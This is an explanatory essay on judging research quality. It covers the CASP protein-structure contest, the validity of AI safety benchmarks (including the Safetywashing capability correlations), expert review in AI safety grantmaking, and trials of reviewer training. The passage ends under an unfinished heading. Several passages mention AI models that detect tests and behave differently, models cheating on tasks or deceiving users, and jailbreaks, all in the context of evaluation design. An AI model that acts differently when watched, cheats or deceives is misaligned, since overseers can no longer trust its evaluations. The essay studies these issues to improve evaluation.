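AlphaFold 2 scored below 70 on only five of about 100 targets. CASP ranks teams by adding up how many standard deviations their score is above the average on each target, and *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* gives totals of 244 for AlphaFold 2 and 92 for the runner-up.

Biologists could accept this result without trusting DeepMind or understanding its neural network, because DeepMind had not chosen the targets or seen the answers. The test may also have attracted DeepMind to the problem. *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* quotes John Moult, one of CASP's founders, as saying that the company wanted a problem where it could "not only show the world but genuinely show themselves" whether it had succeeded.

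The score did not measure everything biologists wanted to know. Bouatta and colleagues compare AlphaFold 2 to a powerful new experimental technique, because it predicts a protein's final shape without explaining how the chain folds into that shape. Moult's 2020 verdict that AlphaFold had "largely solved" structure prediction also applied to the benchmark. He says that many related problems remain open, such as how proteins change shape as they work.

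### What happens after a test is solved

CASP's test for single proteins now has little room left to show improvement. In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (2026), Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues report that accuracy on single proteins barely changed in the 2024 round, probably because most predictions already agree with experiments as closely as experimental error allows. For three targets, an assessor could use the comparison with predictions to suggest corrections to the experimental structures.

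Predictions of the structure of RNA, a molecule related to DNA, were still very poor unless researchers already knew a similar structure. The most likely reason is that far fewer RNA structures are available for training. CASP tested RNA much as it tested proteins, so a trusted test evidently isn't enough to produce a breakthrough when the data or methods are missing.

The organisers responded by concentrating the 2026 round on harder problems where AI methods still struggled, including RNA, drug-like molecules and the complexes that antibodies form with their targets. Over 100 research centres took part, and the results came out at a conference in Rome that began on 30 November. Mao and Yang (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin had come first in several categories, including single proteins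 and antibody complexes. But a first place only shows that the other teams did worse, so it doesn't show whether the antibody problem is nearly solved.

CASP is cheap for a test of this importance. NIH's *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)* records an award of $638,990 for 2023. If the organisers received that much every year, two years of funding for the 2024 round came to about $13,000 for each of its 101 targets. The cost is low because other people do most of the work. Fifty-six research groups supplied structures they were already determining for their own purposes, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues say CASP couldn't function without its assessors.

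CASP's funding has looked fragile. Its grant from an NIH institute was recorded as ending on 31 May 2025, although CASP's website still named that institute as its sponsor during the 2026 round. CASP's format has spread to other problems. Bigler, a science writer at the institute, names two similar contests, one for predicting how proteins interact and one for predicting what they do.

### Conditions for a trusted test

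Speech recognition and CASP suggest four conditions for a test that a divided field will accept:

- **A hidden answer.** A correct answer exists, or soon will, and competitors can't see it.
- **A neutral scorer.** Whoever marks the results gains nothing from who wins.
- **Repeated rounds.** New test items stop teams from tuning their methods to old ones, and organisers can repair a bad scoring rule.
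- **A relevant score.** Improving the score improves something that people outside the contest want.

AI safety also needs the thing being tested to behave the same way outside the test, which speech and protein researchers could take for granted. A protein folds the same way whether or not it is a CASP target, but an AI model might behave differently if it can detect that it is being tested.

### Should AI safety research rely more on metrics?

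Some safety researchers with a background in machine learning want the field to organise its work around metrics. They argue that machine learning is mostly engineering, with little theory that reliably predicts what will work, so researchers make progress by trying many things and keeping whatever improves a score. A good metric turns a vague worry into a problem that thousands of people can work on, and lets them compare different approaches. Using one is also cheaper, faster and less noisy than asking people for their opinions. The point about noise is somewhat persuasive, given how little reviewers agree.

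They also argue that datasets can outlast methods. New methods in machine learning regularly make older ones obsolete, and almost no safety technique from the late 2000s would be useful today, but a good dataset from that time might be. This is a reasonable argument for building tests early, even if all of today's methods turn out to be useless.

The main argument against metrics is that researchers will improve whatever they can measure, whether or not doing so makes AI safer. DARPA could define a correct transcript, but nobody has a comparable definition of a safe model. A popular benchmark could therefore draw talented people away from problems that are harder to measure. The *Alignment Journal*, for example, does not accept benchmark papers.

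Ren, Basart and colleagues supplied the best-known evidence on this dispute in *Safetywashing* (2024). They favour metrics but think many existing ones measure the wrong thing. They worried that a company could train a larger model, get higher "safety" scores, and present ordinary progress in AI as progress in safety.

They tested this in three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning.
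2. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most, to give each model a single capability score. This score captured about 71% of the variation across the 12 benchmarks.
3. For each safety benchmark, they calculated the Spearman correlation between its scores and the capability scores. This correlation compares rankings, so it equals 1 if the most capable model is also the safest, the second most capable is the second safest, and so on.

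The general benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another, so a safety benchmark that correlates with capability at about that level adds little new information. Ren and colleagues counted any correlation below 0.4 as low. In the table, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What a good score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
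| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Answers hard science questions | 0.78 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to defeat its safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with general capability. The negative correlations matter as much as the positive ones, because they show that more capable models were worse in some respects. A developer could accurately report that a new model scored higher on truthfulness even though it had also become more sycophantic and more useful to someone planning an attack.

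Small choices in scoring can decide which kind of benchmark researchers get. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it claims 70% confidence. Many researchers measure this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the model's stated probability and what happened, where lower is better. But for yes-or-no outcomes

Brier score = calibration error + average of p(1 − p)

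where p is how often the model is right at a given level of confidence. Take one model that is right 60% of the time and always says 60%, and another that is right 90% of the time and always says 90%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09. The second model looks better calibrated only because it knows more. In Ren and colleagues' data, Brier scores had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy across language models, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 0.20.

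### What the correlations do and don't establish

A benchmark whose scores correlate highly with general capability can still be useful. Perhaps more capable models really are more truthful, in which case the test is measuring something real that will improve anyway. Ren and colleagues accept this, and conclude that safety researchers should work on problems that won't go away as models grow. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, since a benchmark that produced random numbers would have one too.

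Ren and colleagues' treatment of GPQA is more debatable. Its creators intended it for research on how people can oversee an AI system that knows more than they do. An oversight experiment would use the same model throughout and test whether some method, such as having the model defend its answers, helps people find the truth. Ren and colleagues instead measured how well models answer the questions on their own, which rises with capability. They reply that researchers tend to stop keeping the model fixed once a benchmark becomes popular. In one of their examples, Google DeepMind reported results on part of a bias test as a safety measure, although the test's creators had included that part only for comparison.

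The individual figures are also imprecise. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 for the public ranking site Chatbot Arena, but with 26 models, that is compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 0.8. The figures also cover only models from 2024 or earlier. The correlations can change as models do, so Ren and colleagues recommend measuring them again regularly.

Ren and colleagues go further and call alignment theory "a counterproductive paradigm" for guiding research in machine learning. Their data support a narrower claim, that verbal arguments are a poor guide to which benchmarks will correlate with capability. Ren and colleagues don't test whether theorists have identified the right dangers, and they accept that speculation can help spot possible failures.

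Later work has found more basic weaknesses. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models, and found that only about 16% of the studies used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), by Needham, Edkins and colleagues, examined whether models could tell tests from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline. A good score is weaker evidence of how a model behaves in real use if the model could have recognised the test, although recognising a test doesn't prove that the model behaves differently in it.

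### Where AI safety could have a hidden answer

Some safety problems could support a contest much like CASP. One is finding faults that the organisers have planted in models, like LIGO's fake signals. The organisers should also include some models with no planted fault, so that they can count false alarms as well as misses. Resistance to jailbreaks also suits a contest, because people can usually agree on whether a model has produced forbidden instructions. Using new attacks in each round would make it harder to prepare for the test. The Spearman correlations suggest that such a test would measure something other than general capability.

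Research on oversight can use questions whose answers experts know but the model's supervisors don't. This gets harder as models overtake the experts, though mathematics may remain usable for longer than most subjects because software can check a proof that no person could have found.

Forecasts about new models come closest to CASP's design. When a company is about to release a model, as when a laboratory is about to solve a structure, the answer will soon exist and outsiders don't have it. Researchers could submit predictions of how often the model will cheat on its tasks or deceive its users, and a neutral body could then measure how often it does. New models appear often enough for regular rounds. The contest would show whose theories predict the next model's behaviour, although a theory could do well on every model so far and fail on a much more capable one.

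Other parts of the field have no known answers to test against. Nobody has an independent record of what goals a model has acquired by accident, so an auditor who reports finding none can't be marked right or wrong. A test set can't show whether a theorem about an idealised agent applies to systems that nobody has built. No score can settle whether a funder should care more about deception by future models or harm from present ones. Funders still have to choose, and many rely on people whose judgement they trust.

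## How do grantmakers use expert networks to judge research?

Funders who rely on other people's judgement have to decide whose to trust, which is hard if they can't assess the research themselves. In an established science, they can use a network of trust that researchers have already built. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi explained how such networks work, and his account helps explain why they work less well in a field like AI safety.

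### Polanyi's overlapping neighbourhoods

Polanyi argued in *The Republic of Science* (1962) that each scientist can judge only a small part of science, the work close to their own. A physicist can assess much of physical chemistry, a physical chemist some biochemistry, and a biochemist some physiology. The physicist can't tell whether a physiology paper is any good, but a chain of people connects the two fields, and each can judge the next person's work. If biochemists started to accept sloppy work, physical chemists would notice. Polanyi called these areas of shared competence overlapping neighbourhoods, and thought they kept standards roughly equal across science without anyone in charge.

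This is convenient for a funder, who needs to find only a few respected scientists and can then follow their recommendations to others. Polanyi accepted that the system would sometimes dismiss a good idea for seeming implausible, because he thought journals would otherwise fill up with nonsense.

Expert networks fail grantmakers when a field has too few neighbouring fields, or when experts in those fields can judge only part of the work. Both problems occur in agent foundations, the theoretical branch of AI safety. A logician can check its theorems but probably has no view on whether they will make future AI systems safer, and the people who do have a view mostly work in the field or fund it. A grantmaker can therefore get an independent judgment of the mathematics, but not of its value for safety.

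Some funders employ a programme officer who learns the field and then decides what to fund, some commission reviews from experts, and some delegate the decision to people they trust.

### Programme officers who overrule reviewers

Warren Weaver, who ran the Rockefeller Foundation's natural sciences programme from 1932, is a famous example of a programme officer with wide discretion. Weaver, a mathematician, believed that biology would benefit from the tools of physics and chemistry. He toured laboratories, asked scientists about one another's work, and paid for equipment and for people to move between fields. In 1938 he called the research he was funding "molecular biology". It had hardly any journals or departments of its own at the time. Linus Pauling, George Beadle and Max Delbrück all received Rockefeller support and later won Nobel Prizes.

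In Polanyi's terms, Weaver paid for neighbourhoods to overlap where they hadn't before. But a list of prizewinners is weak evidence that he chose well, because it leaves out the grants that failed. The foundation was also one of the few large funders of this kind of research in the 1930s, so many of the best scientists would have approached it whoever was in charge.

The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), which funds risky energy research for the US government, provides better evidence. It asks outside experts to score every full proposal, but its programme directors can ignore the scores. The directors are technical experts on three-year terms, so they have little career reason to make safe choices. The head of the agency nearly always accepts their recommendations on which projects to fund.

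Goldstein and Kearney examined 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015, with an average of three reviews each, in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (2024). To find out how often directors overruled the reviewers, they compared each programme's choices with what it would have funded on scores alone. If a programme funded nine proposals, for example, they checked which of the nine were outside the top nine by average score. Of 165 completed projects, 55% would not have been funded on scores alone. The figure would have been about 69% if directors had ignored the scores, so the scores mattered somewhat.

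The directors favored proposals that at least one reviewer loved. When Goldstein and Kearney analyzed the highest and lowest scores together, an extra point on the highest score raised the chance of funding by about 16 percentage points. An extra point on the lowest score made no detectable difference. Suppose three reviewers give one proposal scores of 5, 3 and 1, and another 3, 3 and 3. The averages are the same, but a director would be more likely to fund the first.

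Some directors told Goldstein and Kearney that they ignored the scores and read the comments. They also gave less weight to reviewers who were writing about an unfamiliar subject or were harsh with everyone. Simply averaging the scores leaves out these adjustments, which are a large part of what a knowledgeable programme officer can add.

Projects with low scores did about as well as the others on publications, patents and commercial progress such as private investment. This suggests that the directors' choices did no great harm, but a sample of 165 is small. By a rough calculation, the share of projects that led to a publication could differ by up to 15 percentage points between the two groups without the difference being statistically significant. The study also followed the projects for only a few years. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) concluded that the directors'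 autonomy could help the agency succeed but didn't guarantee success.

A bigger gap in the evidence is that nobody knows how the high-scoring projects that ARPA-E turned down would have done with its money. To show that directors choose better than reviewers, someone would have to compare those projects with the low-scoring ones the directors funded.

### Open Philanthropy's reviews of MIRI

In 2016, Open Philanthropy (a large funder of AI safety research, now called Coefficient Giving) tried commissioning reviews while considering a grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked mainly on agent foundations. Open Philanthropy found MIRI especially hard to assess because MIRI was outside mainstream academia and its papers often didn't belong to a particular subfield.

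MIRI chose five recent pieces of work for the assessment. Open Philanthropy divided the questions between two groups, according to an email reproduced in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016). It asked outside academics (seven computer science professors and a graduate student) questions that researchers in neighbouring fields could be expected to answer, such as whether the arguments were sound, whether the results were new and how hard they were to get. It asked its own technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei) how far the work advanced MIRI's agenda and whether more of it would reduce the risks from AI.

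| Work | Subject | Reviewers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | Software that lets a system of logic reason about its own proofs | 1 outside, 2 advisers | Technically impressive, but both advisers doubted that future AI would face the problem |
| *Optimal Predictors* (draft) | Estimating answers that are too hard to compute exactly | 2 outside, 2 advisers | Very mixed |
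| *Inductive Coherence* | Giving probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved | 2 outside, 2 advisers | Competent, but the outside reviewers were not excited by it |
| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* | Learning to predict when the right answers may arrive very late | 2 outside, 2 advisers | A fairly simple result with gaps in the proof |
| Logical induction (unpublished) | Combining the aims of the previous two papers | Christiano and a programme officer | Too early to assess fully |

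The outside reviewer of the first paper estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. Open Philanthropy had trouble finding even one suitable reviewer for that paper, and sent each of the next three papers to two reviewers.

Some of the reviewers disagreed about matters of fact. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) includes the reports of both outside reviewers of the fourth paper. The first reviewer thought an expert could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks and would need a month or two to write a correct proof. The second thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. The second also knew of no other paper on unbounded delays, but the first cited earlier work that allowed for them.

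The reviews were still useful. The first reviewer found errors in the main proof and suspected they could be fixed with considerable effort. Nate Soares, MIRI's director, had predicted that reviewers would find no serious technical flaws. He conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and MIRI published clarifications. Polanyi's neighbours can check proofs well even if they have no interest in AI risk.

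The advisers found it much harder to agree on relevance. They generally doubted that solving MIRI's problems was crucial to making AI safe, and agreed strongly that the work was unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. But Christiano, who had thought about these questions the longest, was more optimistic than the rest. Open Philanthropy thought this might reflect a deeper understanding of the problem. It might also be a selection effect, since people who find a problem important are more likely to spend years on it. Li's estimates of expertise and bias at the NIH depended on having many reviewers and a measure of quality, which a panel of four advisers doesn't provide.

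### What unfavourable reviews can show

Before seeing the reviews, Soares put the chance of a "good" outside verdict at 20% for *Inductive Coherence* and 8% for the paper on delays. MIRI also warned that reviewers with limited time would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress. If so, a poor review is weak evidence. Suppose that good work of this kind gets a poor review 80% of the time, and weak work gets one 95% of the time. A funder who starts out 50% confident that the work is good should end up at

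(0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.46

So a poor review should lower the funder's confidence by only four percentage points. A funder can't take this argument at face value, because any group with strange ideas could make it. But MIRI made it in advance, and Soares also gave only a 10% chance of a good outside verdict on the paper that the reviewer later praised, so the outside academics could evidently be impressed.

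The advisers thought the five pieces of work together amounted to what a bright but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Open Philanthropy therefore decided against granting $1.5 million a year for two years, but still granted $500,000 for one year. It was unsure of its own assessment, wanted a variety of approaches in the field, and credited MIRI with drawing attention to the alignment problem early on. It also wanted to compensate MIRI for the staff time the review had taken. Even after the expert reviews, Open Philanthropy said it could have justified any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year.

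A year later, Open Philanthropy (2017) granted MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as the previous grant. It did so mainly because one machine learning researcher had reviewed MIRI's work on logical induction very positively. Others in the field regarded this researcher as outstanding, and the researcher was interested in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants in the area by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement. It was still sceptical of MIRI's research, based on most of its advisers' opinions.

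One enthusiastic review is weak support for an increase of this size, because a funder that keeps asking experts will eventually find a supporter for almost any project. But Open Philanthropy concluded only that MIRI's research had a real chance of being extremely valuable. One well-informed supporter is better evidence for that than for the claim that the research is probably valuable. The ARPA-E directors who backed proposals with a champion reasoned similarly.

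The episode also showed a weakness in reviewing papers one at a time. Soares agreed that neither *Inductive Coherence* nor the paper on delays was very interesting alone. MIRI found them interesting together because the obvious methods for the two problems were incompatible, and trying to combine those methods led to logical induction. Each outside reviewer assessed only one paper, so they had little chance to see this. MIRI (2016) took logical induction as a sign that the earlier papers had been steps in the right direction. However, the praise for logical induction was about its technical quality, not about whether it would make AI safer.

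### Regranting and the S-process

In regranting, a funder gives several people a budget each and lets them decide alone what to fund, which avoids having to combine their opinions. The charity platform Manifund, for example, has given AI safety researchers money to grant as they choose. Regranting is fast, and it lets people act on knowledge that would be hard to explain to a committee, such as how a former colleague works under pressure.

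Regranting also changes what gets funded, because an applicant has to convince only one person. Suppose that an unusual but good project has a 20% chance of convincing any one of five regranters, and a bad project has a 5% chance. If the regranters judge independently, the chance that at least one of them funds the good project is

1 − (1 − 0.20)⁵ ≈ 0.67

and for the bad project it is about 0.23. If the same five people sat on a panel and voted, the good project would win a majority only 6% of the time, and the bad one 0.1%. With 10 good applicants and 90 bad ones, regranting would fund about seven good projects and 20 bad ones, and the panel would probably fund one project at most. Regranting looks better if bad projects merely waste money. It looks much worse if they can do harm, for example by publishing dangerous information, because the most reckless regranter then decides what happens.

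The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, uses a more elaborate version called the S-process (the S stands for "simulation"). It works roughly like this:

1. Several recommenders read the applications. For each applicant, they state how valuable the first dollars would be and how quickly further money would become less useful.
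2. Software gives each recommender an imaginary budget. The recommenders take turns to give a small amount to whichever applicant they think would make best use of it, allowing for what that applicant has already received from everyone.
3. The recommenders look at the simulated grants, discuss them and revise their figures.
4. The funders decide how much money to entrust to each recommender. The software then calculates the grants, which the funders can adjust.

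Suppose two recommenders, Ana and Ben, have $40,000 each and are considering three applicants. The table shows how much each recommender values the first $10,000 for each applicant. For simplicity, the value of another $10,000 falls by 2 for every $10,000 the applicant has already received, until it reaches zero.

| | Applicant X | Applicant Y | Applicant Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 6 | 0 |
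| Ben | 2 | 5 | 8 |

They then take turns, with Ana first. The number in brackets is the value of that $10,000 to the person giving it.

| Turn | Ana gives $10,000 to | Ben gives $10,000 to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | X (9) | Z (8) |
| 2 | X (7) | Z (6) |
| 3 | Y (6) | Z (4) |
| 4 | X (5) | Y (3) |

X and Z receive $30,000 each and Y receives $20,000. On the third turn, Ben chose Z instead of Y because Ana had just given Y $10,000, which reduced the value he placed on Y's next $10,000 from 5 to 3.

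A panel that averaged the two sets of values would score X and Y at 5.5 and Z at 4. If it could fund only two applicants, it would reject Z, which Ben considers the best of the three. The S-process gives Z as much as X because Ben is enthusiastic about it, even though Ana sees no value in it. If the funders trusted Ana more and gave her $60,000 and Ben $20,000, X would receive $40,000, and Y and Z $20,000 each.

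The S-process makes the recommenders' disagreements visible and stops them from all paying for the same popular applicant. It also gives them a reason to misreport how much they value an applicant. If Ben expects Ana to fund Y anyway, he can understate how much he values Y and save his money for Z. The numbers are still personal judgements, so combining them can't correct a mistake that all the recommenders share.

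The Long-Term Future Fund, another funder of AI safety work, has instead averaged its managers' scores. Managers score an application from −5 to +5, and the fund makes the grant if the average is above a threshold, which at one point was 2.9. An application with scores of 5 and 0 would average 2.5 and miss that threshold, although the S-process would probably give it some money.

### A public panel for alignment research

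Governments usually have to justify their choices more openly than private donors do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund alignment research worldwide. Its first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes how the institute chose among them.

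The institute assessed every application on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team capability, and shortlisted 101. It then worked with these applicants on their budgets, plans and explanations of how the research would help. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and 60 won funding.

The first stage removed about seven in eight applications, and well over half of those that reached the expert reviewers succeeded, so whoever made the first cut had more influence on the outcome than the experts did. A first cut like this may be the only practical way to handle 800 applications. But short applications give applicants little room to explain an unusual idea, and MIRI's experience suggests that some ideas need a lot of explaining.

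The project has tried to connect alignment to more neighbouring fields. Its grantees include economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives shape behaviour, and physicists at Stanford who want to make the training of AI systems more predictable. Other economists can tell whether the economists' work is good economics, which extends Polanyi's chain a little, but someone still has to decide whether that work will help to control an AI system.

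The project has public funding but isn't fully independent of the AI industry. UK AISI lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among its partners, and OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the £27 million total. An AI company might prefer research that makes its products easier to sell over research that suggests it should slow down. Nothing in the announcement indicates that companies influenced the choice of projects.

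### Is the circle too small?

Critics of AI safety funding say that too few people make the decisions and that most of them have similar backgrounds. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, roughly estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants as their main work. Together they directed hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. Coefficient Giving, where Hazell worked until early 2026, is by far the largest funder.

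In 2025 a critic used LinkedIn profiles and official biographies to check the backgrounds of AI safety grantmaking staff at five leading private funders: the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, Macroscopic Ventures, Longview Philanthropy and Open Philanthropy. Nearly all of the staff had gained their experience of philanthropy within effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Six people had worked at other kinds of charity, for example as a fundraiser, but the critic found nobody who had made grants there.

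The critic had run an AI policy group that closed after these funders declined to support it, so the census was not neutral. Online profiles can also be incomplete. But the critic sent a draft to all five funders and said none of their corrections changed the main point.

The critic complained that people with this background rely too much on intuition. Mainstream foundations often publish a scoring form, award points for each criterion and tell applicants how they did. The critic had received only short, general explanations from AI safety funders, and wanted them to adopt written scores and hire experienced grantmakers from elsewhere. Under this proposal, grantmakers could still overrule the scores if they wrote down why.

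One reply is that scoring forms work best where success is easy to count. The critic's experience was in funding services for homeless people, where a funder can check how many people a project has housed. A funder of alignment theory has no such number, and one fund manager told the critic that grantmakers mostly have to make qualitative guesses. Another concern is that applicants will do whatever raises their score, such as holding many useless meetings with officials because the form rewards each one.

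These replies are stronger against mechanical scoring than against the critic's actual proposal, which is close to what ARPA-E already does. ARPA-E's reviewers score proposals on four published criteria, usually weighting impact, technical merit and the team's qualifications at 30% each and management at 10%. Its directors then depart from the scores when they see a reason to. Written scores probably won't make grantmakers agree much more, since reviewers at the NIH and in Norway use them and still disagree a great deal. But the scores would let a funder check after five years which of its criteria had predicted how projects turned out.

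The argument for hiring from mainstream foundations is less convincing. Hazell says funders are missing good opportunities because they have too few grantmakers, and experienced outsiders could help with budgets and management. But they would still depend on others to judge the quality of the research. Polanyi's account suggests that the more serious problem is how few separate experts the funders consult.

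Funders have repeatedly consulted the same experts since the field's early days. Amodei advised Open Philanthropy on MIRI and, by Open Philanthropy's account, also joined the review panel for a grant competition run by the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit. That competition funded 37 projects from nearly 300 applicants, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*, and a MIRI researcher led one of them. Amodei was a natural choice, because few people knew both machine learning and AI safety in 2015. But a researcher turned down by one funder gains little from applying to another if both ask the same experts. The calculation for regranting assumed that five people judged independently. If they all rely on the same friends, the chance that at least one of them backs the unusual project falls from 67% towards 20%.

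### What happened to the grants?

Grantmakers in AI safety mostly support their claims of success with examples. Hazell describes a $250,000 grant in 2019 to a side project run by Stanford students, which became MATS, a programme that trains alignment researchers. MATS had five fellows in its first cohort and now takes about 100 at a time, several times a year. It reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

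This is an impressive return, and a panel might well have rejected a student side project. But Hazell chose this example because it succeeded, and says that many of the other successes are too sensitive to describe. To assess the funder's judgement, we would also need to know how many similar grants failed and what happened to the applicants it rejected. MATS's figure shows that its alumni found jobs in the field, which depends partly on how much the same funders give to the organisations that hire them.

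No comparable figures exist for the S-process or for regranting in AI safety, and the Alignment Project's first grants are too recent to assess. The evidence from other fields is limited and mixed. ARPA-E's directors seem to have lost little by overruling reviewers, but NIH staff who used their discretion in making postdoctoral awards were worse than the reviewers at predicting research careers. Programme officers are therefore not reliably better or worse than panels, and their performance may depend largely on how well they know the field.

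Comparing grantmakers' choices would also miss some of their work. Hazell spent about a third of the job on tasks other than making grants, such as advising organisations and introducing people. Grantmakers may also ask for a different budget, suggest a more ambitious plan or find someone to start a project that nobody has proposed. A funder with average judgement about proposals could still do a lot of good this way, as Weaver may have done by bringing physicists into biology.

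Some people are trying to train more grantmakers because there is a shortage. Kim (2026), in *What's wrong with grantmaking?*, mentions working on a course in the fundamentals of AI safety grantmaking for BlueDot, which teaches people about AI safety. A course can explain how to read a budget or question an applicant, but it is less clear that it can teach someone to recognise good research.

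## Does training make people better reviewers?

Short courses seem to help reviewers find slightly more errors in a paper, but there is little sign that they improve reviews in other ways. Nobody has properly tested whether training helps reviewers judge a paper's importance. Most of the controlled evidence comes from medical journals, where editors can randomly assign reviewers to training and compare the reviews.

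### Planted errors at the *BMJ*

*Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) reports the largest trial, conducted at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. The researchers randomly divided 609 reviewers into three groups. One attended a day-long workshop on what editors want from a review and how to find faults in a medical trial, another received similar material to study at home, and the third received no training.

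The reviewers assessed real papers to which the researchers had added nine major errors and five minor ones. Each reviewer received one paper before the training, a second two or three months after it, and a third about six months later.

| | No training | Workshop | Home study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major errors found, second paper | 2.13 | 2.96 | 3.14 |
| Major errors found, third paper | 2.71 | 3.18 | 3.37 |
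| Quality of review (1 to 5), second paper | 2.56 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Recommended rejection, second paper | 76% | 84% | 92% |

Even the trained reviewers missed about two thirds of the major errors. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) report in *What errors do peer reviewers detect* that the error reviewers found most often was biased randomisation, where researchers assign patients to treatments unfairly. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper noticed this error, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't reject it.

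Schroter and colleagues had decided in advance that editors would care about a difference of 0.4 points in review quality, and neither kind of training produced one that large. They also concluded that the benefits had disappeared by the third paper, but some probably lasted. The trained groups still found about half an error more in that paper than the untrained group, although the difference was no longer statistically significant after adjustments for earlier scores and the number of comparisons. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023), a review of ten trials, gives averages of 3.25 errors for trained reviewers and 2.7 for untrained ones. These averages match the results for the third paper with the two trained groups combined, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference is 0.20 to 0.90.

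Dropouts make this less certain. Reviewers who quit after the first paper had found fewer errors in it than those who stayed (2.11 against 2.67). If people in the home-study group quit because they had never opened the package, the remaining members would make the training look better than it was.

The increase in rejections is also hard to interpret. Every test paper deserved rejection, so a reviewer who had only become more suspicious would look like a better judge. The trained reviewers did find more errors, so they hadn't only become harsher, but a trial needs some sound papers to distinguish better judgment from harshness.

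About four fifths of the people who took either form of training expected their reviews to improve. Courses often ask participants whether they found the teaching useful, but this trial suggests that their answers are a poor measure of how much they learned.

### Mentoring, feedback and checklists

A day of training may be too short. In *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?*, Houry, Green and Callaham (2012) tried a longer programme at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. They paired new reviewers with mentors from the top 5% of the journal's reviewers, who reviewed the same manuscripts and discussed them by phone or email. Over four years, editors gave the 24 mentored reviewers an average rating of 3.5 out of 5, and gave the 22 without mentors 3.4.

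This difference of 0.1 has a confidence interval from −0.4 to 0.6, so the trial was too small to rule out an improvement that editors would notice. The mentoring was also fairly light, since reviewers contacted their mentors only 2.6 times on average during their first three reviews, and nobody checked what they discussed. Houry and colleagues suspect that people need detailed, prompt feedback to learn this kind of writing, and most journals give little feedback and give it late.

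*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) combined five comparisons of trained and untrained reviewers, 616 in total, and found no effect on review quality. But four of the five came from *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, and in one of those only 22 of 150 reviewers were analysed. Cochrane likewise concludes that training may make little or no difference, and has little confidence in most of the evidence. The trials give good reason to doubt that brief training greatly improves reviewers, but they can't rule out a small benefit.

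Uncontrolled studies can make training look better than it is. *A structured, journal-led peer-review mentoring program enhances peer review training* (Lyons-Warren, Aamodt and colleagues, 2024) compared 55 people before and after a mentoring programme. In the *BMJ* trial, untrained reviewers who completed all three reviews improved by 0.17 points, so some of the gain in a before-and-after comparison may come from practice. Journals still have reasons to run such programmes. *Impact of a Mentored Peer-Review Program on the Sponsoring Journal* (Love, Way and colleagues, 2026) describes one that an emergency medicine journal started because it was short of qualified reviewers.

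Training may work better when the task is narrow. Chauvin (2019) found that early-career researchers with some training and a checking tool were better than journals' usual reviewers at noticing when reports of medical trials left out important information. Journals can also bring in expertise they lack. Bruce and colleagues combined two trials and found that adding a statistician to the reviewers raised the quality of the final paper by 0.58 standard deviations. If quality follows a bell curve, the average paper with a statistician would be better than about 72% of papers without one. Both trials took place at the same Spanish journal and covered only 105 manuscripts in total, so the true effect could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 1.0 standard deviations. AI safety journals could also add specialists to check proofs and statistics, but they would find it harder to recruit a specialist in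 which problems matter.

### Choosing reviewers by their reviews

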